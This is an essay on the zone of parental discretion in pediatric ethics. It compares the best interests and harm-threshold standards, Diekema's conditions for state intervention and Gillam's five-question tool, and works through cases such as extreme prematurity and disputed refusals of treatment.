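# The zone of parental discretion in pediatric ethics

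## Who decides for a child, and by what standard

In pediatric ethics, the zone of parental discretion is the range of choices parents may make for their child even when another option would be better for the child, as long as the choice does not seriously harm the child. Lynn Gillam and colleagues at the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne developed the concept as a tool for disputes between parents and doctors. It builds on older debates about who should decide for a person too young to decide, and how good the decision has to be.

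In the United States, a doctor who treats a patient without informed consent may be liable for battery. A four-year-old cannot give that consent, so someone else must decide. When an adult loses the capacity to consent, a substitute can follow what the patient said or wrote while competent. If there is no such record, some courts have told the substitute to work out what the patient would have wanted, which is called substituted judgment. Neither approach helps with a young child, who has never held a considered view about chemotherapy or blood transfusion. For patients who were never competent, the only option left is to go by their interests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. Salter (2026), in *Between Patient, Parent and Provider*, accordingly ranks a patient's well-being above self-determination for children and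 below it for adults.

### Parents first, the state behind them

American law presumes that parents will decide for their children. Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, gives four reasons for this presumption. Most parents love their children and know them well, so they will usually choose well. They are better placed than outsiders to weigh family members' competing interests. They should be free to raise children by their own values and pass those values on. Families also need some freedom from intrusion to flourish. The US Supreme Court gave the presumption constitutional weight. In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor called parents' interest in the care and control of their children "perhaps the oldest of the fundamental liberty interests" that the Court had recognized (quoted in Salter).

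Parents' knowledge of their child is a weaker reason to let them decide than it seems. Archard, Cave and Brierley (2023), in *How should we decide how to treat the child*, point out that knowing a child differs from knowing what is best for the child. A mother can know what frightens her son and what cheers him up without knowing which drug regimen works, and devotion can cloud her judgment about the regimen. Archard and colleagues accept that most parents tend to choose well, which seems enough to support a default in parents' favor that others can rebut.

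Rebutting it is the business of the state, under a doctrine called *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"). The state may act as a substitute parent to protect the life and health of people who cannot look after themselves. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), where it held that "neither rights of religion nor rights of parenthood are beyond limitation" and gave compulsory schooling and limits on child labor as examples. In medicine the usual route is a claim of medical neglect: the state takes temporary custody of the child in order to authorize the treatment that the parents have refused. (Governments also have a police power to protect other people, which might justify compulsory vaccination in an epidemic. Diekema leaves that aside.)

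*Parens patriae* gives the state the power to intervene but does not establish when officials may use it. To decide that, judges and doctors have mostly used the best interests standard.

### Best interests, read strictly and loosely

The usual definition of the best interest standard comes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's 1990 book *Deciding for Others*, which Pringle (2025) quotes at length in *In Defence of the Best Interest Standard*. A surrogate, meaning anyone who decides on a patient's behalf, should choose the option "which will maximally promote the patient's good." To do this, the surrogate lists the available options and works out which of the patient's interests each would advance or thwart. She weights those interests by importance, subtracts the burdens on the patient, and chooses the option with the greatest benefit remaining. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress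 describe the same procedure in their standard textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, and speak of the highest probable net benefit.

Read literally, the standard is very strict. Pringle, who is unusual in defending this reading, explains that it allows other people's interests to count only as means to the patient's good. A father's exhaustion, for example, counts only if it will make him a worse carer. The standard still leaves some room for judgment, because the surrogate weighs the interests, and two conscientious surrogates could weigh the same ones differently.

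Loretta Kopelman, another philosopher, defends the best interests standard and rejects that reading of it. In a 1997 article that Saunders (2020), in *A sufficiency threshold is not a harm principle*, quotes, she conceded that the literal version would demand the best possible outcome for one person whatever happened to everybody else. What the standard really asks, she argued, is that people focus on the child and "select wisely from among alternatives," bearing in mind how lives are bound up together. Kopelman (2009), in *Why the Capta's Baby Doe Rules Should Be Rejected*, breaks this down into three requirements, which together are sufficient:

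- Decision-makers use the best information available and take it as their *prima facie* duty (a duty that holds unless something outweighs it) to maximize the person's long-term benefits and minimize the burdens.
- Their choice meets a minimum threshold of acceptable care, which usually means what reasonable, informed people of good will would accept in the person's circumstances.
- The choice is compatible with the moral and legal duties that people owe to those who cannot decide for themselves.

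Most of the standard's flexibility comes from the *prima facie* clause. Kopelman writes that a heart and lung transplant might be best for a patient, but nobody has an actual duty to provide one if no organs are available. Reasonable families may also differ, and one may try a highly experimental treatment to gain their infant a little time while another may prefer comfort care at home. But parents who want to treat cancer with warm baths instead of proven chemotherapy are wrong, and others should challenge them. Kopelman objects to calling this a "good enough" standard because people should aspire to more than the minimum.

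The two versions give different answers about an ordinary errand. Diekema describes putting his children in the car so that he can fetch a coffee and pick up a video. The drive exposes them to a small but measurable risk of a crash and doesn't benefit them. Under the literal standard, he ought to stay home because that is better for the children. Under Kopelman's version, he may go because the risk is slight, his own wishes count for something, and no reasonable person would call the trip poor care. Pringle notes that the competing interest here is just Diekema's own, not a larger good of "the family". If anything, this strengthens the example, since hardly anyone thinks a parent must give up coffee to avoid so small a risk.

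### Diekema's harm threshold

Diekema objects to using best interests as the test for overruling parents, partly because the test is hard to apply. It is easier to apply to a transfusion that will save a child's life than to the repair of a cleft lip. Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse the transfusion may sincerely believe that they are protecting their child's salvation, and a judge cannot use the test to decide whose idea of the child's good should prevail. Doctors also tend to reduce a child's interests to medical ones, counting the better odds of surviving leukemia but giving too little weight to what the treatment will put the child through.

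These objections do not establish Diekema's harm threshold, because harm is not obviously easier to define. Archard and colleagues report that even Dominic Wilkinson, a prominent advocate of such a threshold, concedes that it may be just as vague. Diekema more or less accepts this about his own terms, "significant" and "serious," which will always need interpreting. His main objection is that best interests is the wrong test, however clearly it is stated. Most children would benefit from college, he notes, but society does not generally require parents to provide it, or to find the best elementary school. He argues that in medical disputes, American courts have generally ruled against parents when a child's life was in danger and a good treatment was available, and have otherwise left parents wide discretion. Kopelman herself, writing with Kenneth DeVille, justified state coercion where there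 was clear evidence of "likely and serious harm." Diekema comments that people who write this way are using some other threshold and still calling it best interests.

Saunders thinks Diekema is partly proposing a new rule and partly giving the existing one a better label, and that seems right. Diekema's rule differs from the literal standard, but it may differ from Kopelman's version in little more than vocabulary, since her second requirement already contains a minimum threshold.

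Diekema's claim describes American courts better than English ones. In England, as Archard and colleagues explain, a local authority must show actual or likely significant harm before a court will place a child in care. The High Court does not require this when it settles a dispute over medical treatment. The judge decides independently what is best for the child, and the Court of Appeal has refused to add a harm test, calling best interests "the established yardstick." Harm may still influence which disputes reach court. The barrister Victoria Butler-Cole, whom they quote, says that doctors tend to go to court only when they feel strongly that the parents' course would be completely contrary to their duties to the child.

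Diekema's replacement standard needs a definition of harm. The usual one comes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who in 1984 defined harm as a setback to a person's interests. A person has an interest in something when she stands to gain or lose by how it turns out, and *Telling is Caring*, a 2026 paper on dying children, stresses that she can have interests without being able to voice them. Feinberg added that the setback must be wrongful, so foiling a burglary does not harm the burglar. Both standards therefore depend on the child's interests, but the best interests standard favors the option that advances them furthest, while the harm standard is concerned with large losses. The interests whose loss Feinberg counted as serious include physical health, freedom from absorbing pain, minimal intellectual acuity and emotional stability. Philosophers still dispute the baseline from which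 to measure a setback. Diekema compares the parents' choice with the other options and asks whether it makes serious harm significantly more likely.

If it does, he is still not ready to call in the state. He sets eight conditions, which fall into five groups.

| What the conditions test | Conditions for overriding a refusal |
|---|---|
| Seriousness | The refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm. The harm is imminent; if it is not, doctors should keep negotiating. |
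| Necessity | Preventing the harm requires the treatment that the parents have refused. |
| Efficacy | The treatment has a proven record of preventing the harm. It does not itself carry a significant risk of serious harm, and its balance of benefits over burdens is clearly better than that of the parents' option. |
| Least intrusion | No alternative that the parents would find more acceptable would also prevent serious harm. |
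| Impartiality | The state would intervene in every similar case. Most parents would agree that it was reasonable to do so. |

Impartiality makes the parents' reasons irrelevant. For Diekema, refusing a transfusion on religious grounds is no different from refusing it for fear of tainted blood, because the child faces the same danger.

The efficacy conditions can decide a case by themselves. Colin Newmark was a young boy in Delaware with Burkitt's lymphoma, a fast-growing cancer. His Christian Scientist parents refused chemotherapy that offered him a less than 40% chance of survival. Diekema calculates that the refusal raised Colin's risk of death from 60% to 100%, which is plainly a significant risk of serious harm. Delaying treatment by more than a few days would have made things worse, and no other proven treatment existed. The Delaware Supreme Court nevertheless sided with the parents,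 because the chemotherapy was toxic and dangerous and would probably fail. Diekema accepts that one could weigh the risks and benefits differently than the court did. But under his conditions, serious harm from the parents' decision is never enough to justify state intervention; the state must also offer something clearly better.

### Guiding parents and overruling them

Much of the dispute between "best interests" and "harm" comes from confusing two questions: what parents should aim for when they choose, and when someone else may stop them. Buchanan and Brock called the answers to the first guidance principles and the answers to the second intervention principles. They thought best interests could serve as a guidance principle but would be "wholly inappropriate" as an intervention principle. *Harm is all you need?* observes that Diekema similarly accepts best interests as the guide for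 decisions and uses harm only to judge whether to intervene.

The distinction now has wide support in American pediatric ethics. In June 2022, 17 scholars, including Diekema and Kopelman, met at Saint Louis University to debate standards for pediatric decisions, and the meeting led to six consensus recommendations the following year. Salter, who also took part, describes the resulting framework, which sets different principles for parents, clinicians and the state. Under this framework, parents should protect and promote the child's interests while balancing them against practical constraints and other obligations. Clinicians should start by recommending what best serves the child's medical interests. The state should intervene only when Diekema's threshold is met.

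Salter presents a case that separates how parents should decide from when others may overrule them. Jaylen is nine and has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, which conventional drugs have not controlled. His specialist recommends infliximab, a stronger drug that works on the immune system. His parents worry about the long-term effects of suppressing his immunity and want to try an elimination diet that has no published evidence behind it. The doctor fears that the disease will progress, stunt his growth and put him in the hospital, but agrees that he is in no immediate danger. The parents are devoted to their son and are trying to do what is good for him, so their motives satisfy a guidance principle. They have probably picked the worse option, but under Diekema's conditions it looks as though no one may overrule them for now, since the harm is not imminent. That could change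 if Jaylen starts to deteriorate, even if his parents' motives stay the same.

Pringle rejects the distinction between guidance and intervention principles. He argues that a person who decides for someone else is a fiduciary, like a trustee, and holds the power only to use it for that other person's good. Using it for anything else is misuse, and that alone is a reason to intervene. On this view, the same principle guides the decision and determines when others have reason to intervene. Buchanan and Brock would reply that falling short of an ideal is different from breaching a duty, even in a relationship as demanding as a parent's.

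Pringle's view is less severe in practice than it sounds, because he would have the state ask whether the parents decided loyally and carefully rather than substitute its own opinion of what was best. He also lets parents consider their own interests when deciding how much of their money and effort to spend beyond a decent minimum. His main disagreement with Diekema is over what an official should examine. Diekema would have the official look only at what is likely to happen to the child, whereas Pringle would have the official examine the parents' reasoning, and he thinks a decision based on false premises can justify intervention even when the likely harm is small.

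## What the zone is and how it is applied to a case

Gillam and her colleagues developed the zone of parental discretion over two or three years of advising hospital staff about particular children, rather than deriving it from the theory of guidance and intervention. The Children's Bioethics Centre at the Royal Children's Hospital has offered ethics consultations since 2005. Any member of staff can request one, but families cannot. For a serious case, the centre calls the child's clinicians to a meeting with doctors, nurses, allied health professionals and ethicists from a panel of about 50, Gillam explains in the Pediatric Ethics Podcast interview *Zone of Parental Discretion*.

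Disagreements with parents make up a good part of this work, though the figures vary. The University of Melbourne reports that the centre has advised on more than 180 cases, and that parents disagreed with the doctors' recommendation in about 22% of them. In her lecture slides *The ethics of disagreement between treating team and parents*, Gillam (2012) gave a figure of about 70% of referrals. Her figure may be higher because she counted any difference in point of view between parents and staff, even without open conflict.

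### A question the meetings could answer

The group typically began its meetings by discussing what was best for the child, and in quite a few cases the discussion kept returning to the same points. Sometimes the considerations seemed purely subjective, or the medical outlook was too uncertain to identify the best course. In other cases the parents and doctors valued different things. The group made more progress when it asked how bad the parents' choice would be and whether it would harm the child.

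Gillam's standard example is a child in intensive care who has severe brain damage, probably has no awareness and cannot come off the ventilator. The doctors believe the child will never recover and want to withdraw ventilation so that the child can die peacefully. The parents strongly object. To settle this by best interests, the group would have to decide whether dying is better for the child than staying alive, which is hard to be sure of when the child does not seem to be in distress. The group can more easily judge whether continued ventilation is harming the child. Nobody can see any sign of suffering, so the group can conclude that it is not, and the parents' wish can stand.

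The harm question is easier partly because it shifts the burden of proof. If nobody can tell whether death would be better for the child, the best interests standard cannot settle the dispute, but the same uncertainty favors the parents once the doctors have to show harm. Gillam acknowledges that this answer does not fully reassure clinicians. They worry that a sedated child may be suffering without showing it. They also regret losing the chance of a good death, because instead of dying in a planned withdrawal with the family present, the child may die months later after a cardiac arrest and a failed resuscitation. Some parents, though, think a good death is one in which the child fights to the end. Asking about harm did not remove this disagreement over values, but it left the group with less of it to resolve.

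Parents' wishes do not always prevail in end-of-life cases. When asked whether the service had ever recommended ending life support against parents' wishes, Gillam recalled decisions to stop dialysis and experimental treatment, but none to withdraw ventilation.

### The published versions

Gillam used the name in a 2010 editorial in the *Monash Bioethics Review* and developed the idea in a 2016 article in *Clinical Ethics*. The book-length account is *When Doctors and Parents Disagree* (Federation Press, 2016), edited by Rosalind McDougall, Clare Delany and Gillam. McDougall, Gillam and Hugo Gold, who had chaired the hospital's ethics committee, wrote the opening chapter on the tool. Later chapters apply it to refusals of treatment, requests for treatment, and procedures on healthy children, such as surgery to pin back prominent ears.

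Gillam's article defines the zone as an "ethically protected space" for parents' decisions, including suboptimal ones. Wilkinson (2016) quotes this definition in the book chapter *Who should decide for critically ill neonates and how*. In her 2012 slides, Gillam had called the space "ethically and legally protected." The shorter wording is safer because the English High Court decides by best interests and need not leave parents any such space.

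Gillam pictures the zone as having two boundaries. The upper boundary is the optimal choice, which is entirely in the child's interests. The lower boundary is probable significant harm, which for now means a large and likely setback to the child's interests. Choices between the two are good enough. The book draws this as three concentric circles, with the child's best interests in the middle, the zone around them and possible harm on the outside.

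Alderson (2017), in *Children's consent and the zone of parental discretion*, objects that calling a choice suboptimal falsely implies that there is always an optimal one. She had interviewed parents who were deciding about heart surgery for their children, and they felt forced to pick whichever dreaded option seemed least harmful. Gillam's own account of the zone's origins supports the point, since the idea grew out of cases in which nobody could identify the best course. But the objection does little to weaken the tool, because clinicians can judge that a choice will not seriously harm a child without knowing where the zone's top boundary is. They only need an alternative to compare it with, usually the treatment they recommend. Alderson's other complaint, that the book gives no evidence that the tool leads to better outcomes for families, is harder to answer.

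### The five questions

The tool has five questions, which clinicians answer in order. *Navigating the Zone of Parental Discretion*, a presentation by Stewart, a Canadian hospital ethicist, divides them into two stages. The first three questions concern harm from the parents' decision, and the last two concern harm from overriding it.

1. What do the parents want? This is not always clear, and clinicians should clarify it before going further.
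2. How would carrying out the parents' decision affect the child? Clinicians should consider the full range of benefits and burdens, including whether the child can play, go to school and live at home.
3. Are these effects bad enough to count as probable significant harm?
4. How would it affect the child if clinicians resisted or overrode the decision, or tried to and failed?
5. If that would be bad for the child, would it be more harmful than the parents' decision?

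The version in Gillam's 2012 slides had seven steps. Clinicians listed the options, set out the benefits and risks of each, decided which was best and asked what the parents wanted. They then judged whether the parents' decision was inside the zone. If it was, they had no reason to oppose it. If not, they tried to change the parents' minds, with legal action as a last resort. The five questions drop the step of deciding which option is best and add a separate step on the harm of overriding the parents. In 2012, Gillam mentioned the emotional and social effects of going against the parents, but only as part of working out the child's best interests.

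The questions have three possible results.

| Would the parents' choice probably cause significant harm? | Would overriding it harm the child more? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The question does not arise | The choice is inside the zone and stands, even if another would be better. |
| Yes | No | The choice is outside the zone, and clinicians should try to override it. |
| Yes | Yes | The choice is outside the zone but stands, because overriding it would be worse for the child. |

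The Conversation's *When parents disagree with doctors on a child's treatment*, the Melbourne team's 2016 account for the general public, illustrates the first two results. If parents prefer a form of surgery that is not the best available but is still very likely to work, doctors should accept their choice. If parents refuse the physiotherapy their child needs to walk again, their decision is outside the zone and doctors should override it. The article goes directly from placing a decision outside the zone to overriding it, without comparing the two harms, so a reader could easily miss the third result.

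*When Doctors and Parents Disagree* does compare the harm of a parental refusal with the harm of overriding it. Aspinall's (2016) review of the book describes one of its cases, a girl with cerebral palsy, a severe intellectual disability and difficulty swallowing. She is grossly undernourished, yet she seems happy and giggles during her appointment. Her parents refuse a feeding tube because they fear she will become too heavy to look after at home and because she would lose the pleasure of eating. If the clinicians decide that continued undernourishment is a serious setback and that the refusal is therefore outside the zone, they must still consider what imposing the tube would do to her. If she would end up living away from her parents and siblings, that could be the greater harm, and the refusal should then stand.

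None of the five questions is about why the parents chose as they did. In one of Gillam's teaching cases, a seven-year-old girl is recovering from an appendectomy and an infection. Her doctors advise one more night in the hospital, but her parents want to take her home so that the whole family can watch her brother play in the local football final. Gillam judges the decision by how leaving early is likely to affect the girl, not by whether her parents are thinking of her or her brother. If the infection is under control, leaving early would probably do her little harm.

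Stewart allows an exception when clinicians consider overriding the parents, presumably because the parents' reasons can affect how they would respond and so what happens to the child. According to Kingsley and Derrington's *Parental Reasons, Ethical Responses* (2025), Moore and Caruso Brown give reasons more weight, arguing that they can make an otherwise unacceptable choice acceptable, or the reverse. Their article drew 17 commentaries, several of them critical of that claim. A Royal Children's Hospital publication list includes a piece by Gillam and S. Court in the same issue on how parents' reasons could shift a refusal into the zone, so Gillam may no longer regard reasons as simply irrelevant.

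### A baby born at 24 weeks

In *Decision-making at the borderline of viability* (Gillam, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2017), Gillam works through a case in detail. A woman went into labor at 23 weeks of pregnancy, about four months early. She and her husband did not want doctors to resuscitate the baby or use invasive treatment. Doctors stopped the labor, but it began again at 24 weeks. After further discussion the parents agreed to resuscitation, and the baby survived to go home. A neonatologist (a specialist in newborn care) later said that he would have overruled the parents if they had kept refusing. If they had then declined to take the baby home, he would have looked for adoptive parents. Gillam considers whether he would have been right to treat the baby against the couple's wishes.

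Gillam begins with the parents' decision. Clinicians should make sure the parents understand the baby's condition and should talk through their fears, including any bad experience of disability. But she sees nothing inherently suspect in the decision, since these parents were asking for what neonatologists often hope the parents of other babies will "come around to".

She then compares the baby's two possible futures. With palliative care he will almost certainly die soon, in his parents' arms and without suffering. Intensive care would begin with invasive procedures, constant noise and light, and little physical contact with his parents. After some weeks he might die anyway. He might also go home with no significant disability, or with any of a range of problems.

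Gillam finds it hard to say whether palliative care is so much worse for the baby than life-prolonging treatment that choosing it would harm him. His interest in being comfortable now competes with his interest in a longer life. The available evidence is little help in predicting how an individual baby will do, and people disagree about how much pain and risk it is reasonable to impose for the chance of a good life. She thinks the parents and the neonatologist may both have reasonable answers.

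Overriding the parents would also cause problems. They would have to care for a baby whose treatment they had opposed, and if he survived with serious disabilities, his chances of happiness would depend mostly on them. They might not agree to adoption. If they accepted foster care, he might pass through several short placements and lose touch with his siblings. Gillam also considers trying intensive care for a limited time. She regards stopping treatment as ethically equivalent to never starting it, but stopping can be emotionally harder for parents and staff, and a trial would still put the baby through the procedures.

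Finally, she asks whether anyone can be "sure enough" that the parents' decision is "bad enough" to justify overriding it. She answers no, but notes that she lacks detailed information about the case.

It is unclear whether she thinks the refusal is inside the zone, or outside it but better left alone, because she does not keep the questions separate here. She insists that the right comparison is between palliative care with the parents' support and intensive care without it. This comparison counts the damage done by overriding the parents in the test of whether their choice is harmful, whereas under the five questions that damage is considered only afterward.

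The five questions and the single comparison that Gillam uses for the baby can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that clinicians could score a child's prospects out of 100 and that a shortfall of 30 counted as significant harm, although the Melbourne work proposes no such scale. The recommended treatment scores 80 if the parents support it and 50 if a court imposes it, while the parents' choice scores 40. Under the five questions, the parents' choice is outside the zone because it falls 40 points short of the recommended treatment with parental support. Imposing treatment leaves the child only 30 points short of that same score, so doctors should override the parents. Under Gillam's single comparison, the parents' choice stands because it is only 10 points worse than imposed treatment, which is not significant harm.

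The single comparison is more realistic, because treatment with willing parents is not available when the parents are unwilling. It is also more generous to parents, because doctors must show that imposed treatment would be much better for the child. Under the five questions, once the refusal has counted as harmful, imposed treatment need only be no worse.

### The zone and the grey zone

Neonatologists already had a similar-sounding idea. In the "grey zone," as Wilkinson defines it, doctors will resuscitate a newborn and provide intensive care if the parents want this, and palliative care if they do not. In 1983, a US presidential commission similarly recommended following parents' wishes if the benefit of treatment was ambiguous or uncertain. Many guidelines have since defined the grey zone by the length of the pregnancy, with reasonable international agreement that it covers the 23rd and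 24th completed weeks.

Wilkinson would define the grey zone by prognosis instead. Treatment would be optional when a baby who receives it has a 50% to 90% chance of dying or surviving with profound disability. Below 50%, doctors should usually treat. He gives the example of two women in labor at 24 weeks and four days. One has had steroids to help the baby and is expecting a well-grown girl, whose chance of a poor outcome is about 33%. The other has not had steroids and is expecting a small boy, whose chance is about 82%, so only the boy is in the grey zone.

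This approach may give a different answer from Gillam's for the 24-week baby. In the joint article, Wilkinson cites Australian and New Zealand figures in which 66% of babies who entered intensive care at 24 weeks survived. American and British studies suggest that around 20% of survivors at this age have severe disabilities. About 53% of the babies admitted would therefore survive without a severe disability, which would put a typical baby just outside the grey zone and make it justifiable to overrule the parents. But Wilkinson's table places the average 24-week baby among the optional cases, and he declines to give a verdict without more information about the baby. In a survey he cites, 94% of Australian neonatologists were prepared to withhold resuscitation at 24 weeks if parents asked. In a later debate, *Should Parents be able to Request Non-Resuscitation*, Wilkinson maintains that parents'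 wishes should prevail when the risk of death or severe illness is very high, but not for every extremely premature baby.

Every case in the grey zone is also in the zone of parental discretion, but the zone of parental discretion is broader. It applies to children of all ages and to decisions unrelated to resuscitation. It is also a tool for disagreements, whereas in the grey zone doctors already agree that the parents should decide. Gillam argues that the zone of parental discretion also does not depend on medical uncertainty. The doctors of the child on the ventilator had little doubt about the prognosis, yet the parents' wish could still fall inside the zone. Wilkinson partly disagrees, because he thinks that even when the medical facts are clear, there may be uncertainty about what the child's life will be like and how to weigh its good and bad parts.

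*Limits of life and ethical imperatives* (Cabar, 2026) brings the two ideas closer together. Cabar, a Brazilian physician, uses the Spanish bioethicist Diego Gracia's ranking, which puts the duties to avoid harm and to be just before beneficence and autonomy. For babies born at 24 weeks without severe complications, he thinks the prognosis is so uncertain that neither resuscitation nor palliative care clearly violates the duty to avoid harm, so the parents may choose. This agrees with Gillam's answer, but it rests mainly on uncertainty, as the grey zone does. If the baby later develops irreversible organ failure and chronic pain, Cabar would have the team limit treatment even if the parents want to continue. He would also allow limits on treatment to meet other patients' needs when intensive care beds are scarce. Gillam agrees that fair allocation can outweigh parents' wishes, but she treats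 it as a separate issue from whether their choice is bad for the child.

Vicki Xafis, the third ethicist in the joint article, goes further than the other two. She argues that when nobody can tell whether a baby will survive or be severely disabled, neither the harm principle nor best interests can guide the decision, and clinicians should not overrule parents who decline treatment. Gillam still applies the harm test in such cases, but requires those who want to override the parents to be sure enough of the harm.

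### What the zone adds to the harm threshold

Diekema sees the zone as compatible with his harm threshold. In *New ethical guidance on pediatric decision making*, he describes the zone as the space between the best interests standard, which is the ideal guide, and the point at which a refusal becomes unacceptable under the harm principle. On this description, the zone consists of the decisions that the harm threshold leaves to parents.

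The five questions add to the threshold a comparison with the harm of overriding the parents. Diekema's conditions for state intervention take account of the burdens of treatment, and one could stretch them to include the effects of a court order on family life. But he does not make those effects a separate test, and clinicians focused on the treatment could overlook them.

The tool also has a wider scope. Diekema was asking when the state may intervene, while the Melbourne team wanted to help clinicians with any disagreement over a child's care, including requests for treatment that the clinicians consider wrong. In one of Gillam's teaching cases, a 10-year-old boy wakes up after a car crash that killed his brother and asks where his brother is. His parents say that his brother is at home, and they want the staff to hide the death from the boy until he leaves the hospital several weeks later.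 The staff think he would be better off hearing the truth now. This dispute is unlikely to reach a judge, but the nurses still need to know what to tell the boy if he asks again.

*Reconsidering Inducing Immunity* (2026) questions how far clinical ethics can be separated from state power. It argues that clinicians who consider a parent's choice harmful may interfere with it only through a court, a child protection agency or another public institution. This argument is persuasive for surgery that parents have refused, but less so for the boy in the hospital, because a nurse who answers his question truthfully goes against his parents' wishes without forcing any treatment on him.

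In her 2012 slides, Gillam credits the American pediatrician and ethicist Lainie Friedman Ross, along with Buchanan, Brock and Diekema, with the view that only a risk of serious harm justifies intervention. Ross's own theory, constrained parental autonomy, lets parents balance a child's interests against those of the rest of the family as long as they meet the child's basic needs. Her theory is broader than Gillam's because Ross uses it both to guide parents and to limit them, while the five questions are only for deciding whether to accept what parents have chosen. A choice that would leave a child far worse off than the recommended treatment is outside Gillam's zone, but it may still be within Ross's limit, depending on which needs count as basic.

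### Parents who would react badly

Weighing the harm of a refusal against the harm of overriding it seems to favor parents who would react badly to being overruled. Suppose two couples each refuse a feeding tube for their daughter, and the girls are equally undernourished. If a court orders the tubes, one couple will be upset but keep caring for their daughter, while the other will give theirs up to foster care. Overriding would harm the second girl more, so her parents' refusal is more likely to stand. Parents who understood this could get their way by making threats.

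The order of the questions provides a partial answer. Aspinall explains that clinicians decide whether the choice is outside the zone before they consider what overriding it would do. The second couple's threat therefore does not make their refusal less harmful, and the clinicians still have reason to keep trying to change the couple's minds. But the couple gets its way. If clinicians instead use the single comparison that Gillam applied to the 24-week baby, the parents' reaction does widen the zone.

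A better answer is that ignoring the reaction would make the girl suffer for her parents' behavior. If imposing the tube would leave her worse off than going without it, imposing it does her no good, even if her parents are to blame. *What's in It for the Kid?* (2026), which discusses children with severe neurological impairments, similarly notes that not overriding parents' decisions can sometimes contribute to a child's wellbeing.

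The problem also arises only when overriding the parents would harm the child more than their choice would. *Where angels fear to tread* (Pickering, 2016) describes a premature baby with a severe heart defect whose parents refuse surgery because they believe that whatever is natural is good. He will probably die within a month without the operation, but has a reasonable chance of reaching adulthood with it. Angry parents, or even a childhood in foster care, would hardly be worse for him than death. Threats are more likely to make overriding the more harmful option when the harm of the parents' choice is serious but not overwhelming, as with the feeding tube.

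Parents do not fully control how harmful overriding would be, either. Wilkinson observes that where good foster care or adoption is readily available, it may be an option even for a very ill child, and where it is not, parents are likely to get much more discretion. It is uncomfortable that a local care budget affects how much harm a child has to put up with. But a government can weaken such threats by paying for better foster care, and clinicians can check whether the parents are likely to carry them out.

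The unfairness between the two couples remains. Diekema requires the state to intervene in all similar cases if it intervenes in one, and the two girls have the same condition and need the same treatment. If their different home lives after a court order made the cases dissimilar, the second couple would be excused by a difference they created. Backing down also puts other children at risk, because a hospital known for it would probably receive more threats. Clinicians who ask the five questions about one child at a time will not take that into account.

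## Why parents may choose less than the best

Under the five questions, the parents' choice stands if it would not seriously harm the child. A harm threshold alone does not produce this result. Archard and colleagues imagine parents and doctors who disagree about which of two treatments is better but agree that neither would significantly harm the child. The threshold rules out neither treatment, so it cannot determine who should choose. A hospital could keep the same threshold but presume in favor of its doctors, and parents would then have to accept the doctors' suboptimal choices unless those choices would significantly harm the child.

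The argument for the zone therefore needs a second premise, that parents have a prior claim to decide. Gillam starts from what she calls their "strong ethical (and legal) claim," but Archard and colleagues object that supporters of the zone too often take this for granted. Gillam has described the claim as widely recognized, and the legal scholars Cressida Auckland and Imogen Goold cite the international media attention that some court cases attracted as evidence that the law conflicts with what many people believe. Neither point shows that the claim is justified, because a widely held belief can be wrong.

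An argument that parents may choose less than the best has to justify accepting a choice even when another would be better for the child. If parents usually choose well, that is a reason to let them decide, but it doesn't justify accepting a choice that is clearly worse. Some of the best-known arguments for parental discretion do not meet this requirement.

### Children are not part of their parents

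Adults may refuse treatment for themselves, even when it would save their lives. If raising a child is part of a person's own life, perhaps parents should have the same freedom to decide for the child.

Wilkinson and Savulescu (2018), in *Ethics, conflict and medical treatment for children*, compare two patients to show why respect for a patient's self-determination does not justify following parents' wishes for a baby. Colin Giles is a fictional young adult with an incurable brain disorder who is unconscious and on life support. Before he deteriorated, he told his partner that he wanted to stay on life support and try an experimental treatment, though he knew it had little chance of working. His doctors think that continuing is futile. Wilkinson and Savulescu see a strong argument for doing what Colin wanted, as long as it does not use up resources that other patients need. Charlie Gard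 was a real baby on life support whose parents wanted to take him abroad for an experimental treatment and lost in the English courts in 2017. Charlie had never been able to form a wish about his treatment, so following his parents' wishes would not have respected his self-determination.

John Stuart Mill, whose defense of individual liberty is the usual starting point for harm thresholds, rejected the idea that this liberty extended to control over one's children. He complained that people resented any interference with a father's control as if his children were "literally, and not metaphorically, a part of himself." An adult's freedom to run her own life includes refusing medical treatment, but it does not include running somebody else's life, and hardly anyone believes that it does when the stakes are high. In 2017, a couple in Michigan refused treatment for their newborn daughter's jaundice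 because they believed that prayer would heal her, and she died two days later of a condition that doctors can readily treat.

Wilkinson and Savulescu still ask what right doctors or courts have to intervene if a decision is unlikely to cause the child significant harm. The question assumes that the decision already belongs to the parents. If the child is a separate person, her doctors are responsible for her too and could ask the parents the same question. The argument from autonomy is right that raising a child takes up a large part of a parent's own life. Parents therefore have a lot at stake in how it goes, and others should consider their interests, but those interests don't give them a right to decide.

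### Knowledge and love

A more promising argument is that the decision should go to whoever is most likely to make it well. Parents know their child better than anyone else does and care about the child more, so they are the likeliest to choose well and should decide. Buchanan and Brock thought these two reasons "obvious and compelling." Parents' lawyers have relied on the first of them in recent English cases about children with life-limiting conditions, arguing that only a risk of significant harm should allow a court to intervene. The courts rejected the argument, but it has since inspired provisions in bills before Parliament, according to Bridgeman (2024), in *Rights of the Child or Parental Authority in Children's Medical Treatment Cases?*

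Archard and colleagues distinguish knowing a child from knowing what is best for the child, and the distinction applies to more than parents' ignorance of medicine. Parents may know what makes their daughter happy, but those facts do not establish what anyone ought to do for her. They may also know exactly what would be best for her without knowing how to bring it about.

Parents' knowledge of their child is sometimes decisive. If they remember that their son had a serious allergic reaction to an antibiotic, his doctors need to take that into account. Parents can also describe daily life for a child with a severe disability, which helps determine whether a burdensome treatment is worthwhile. But parents can give doctors this information without making the decision themselves. An English judge drew this distinction in the case of MB, an infant with spinal muscular atrophy, which causes severe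 muscle weakness. He valued the parents' views because they spent so much time with their son, but called their wishes "wholly irrelevant" to his best interests, except for what they revealed about the value of his relationship with his parents.

Parents' closeness to their child can also mislead them. Charlie Gard's parents spent hours at his bedside and believed that he was aware of them and responded, but his nurses and doctors saw no response. Wilkinson and Savulescu point out that in such cases the parents may be too hopeful or the staff too gloomy, so someone has to judge the evidence. Presumably some of what parents notice is hard to put into words, which would justify giving their account more weight than an ordinary witness's, but not accepting it regardless of the other evidence.

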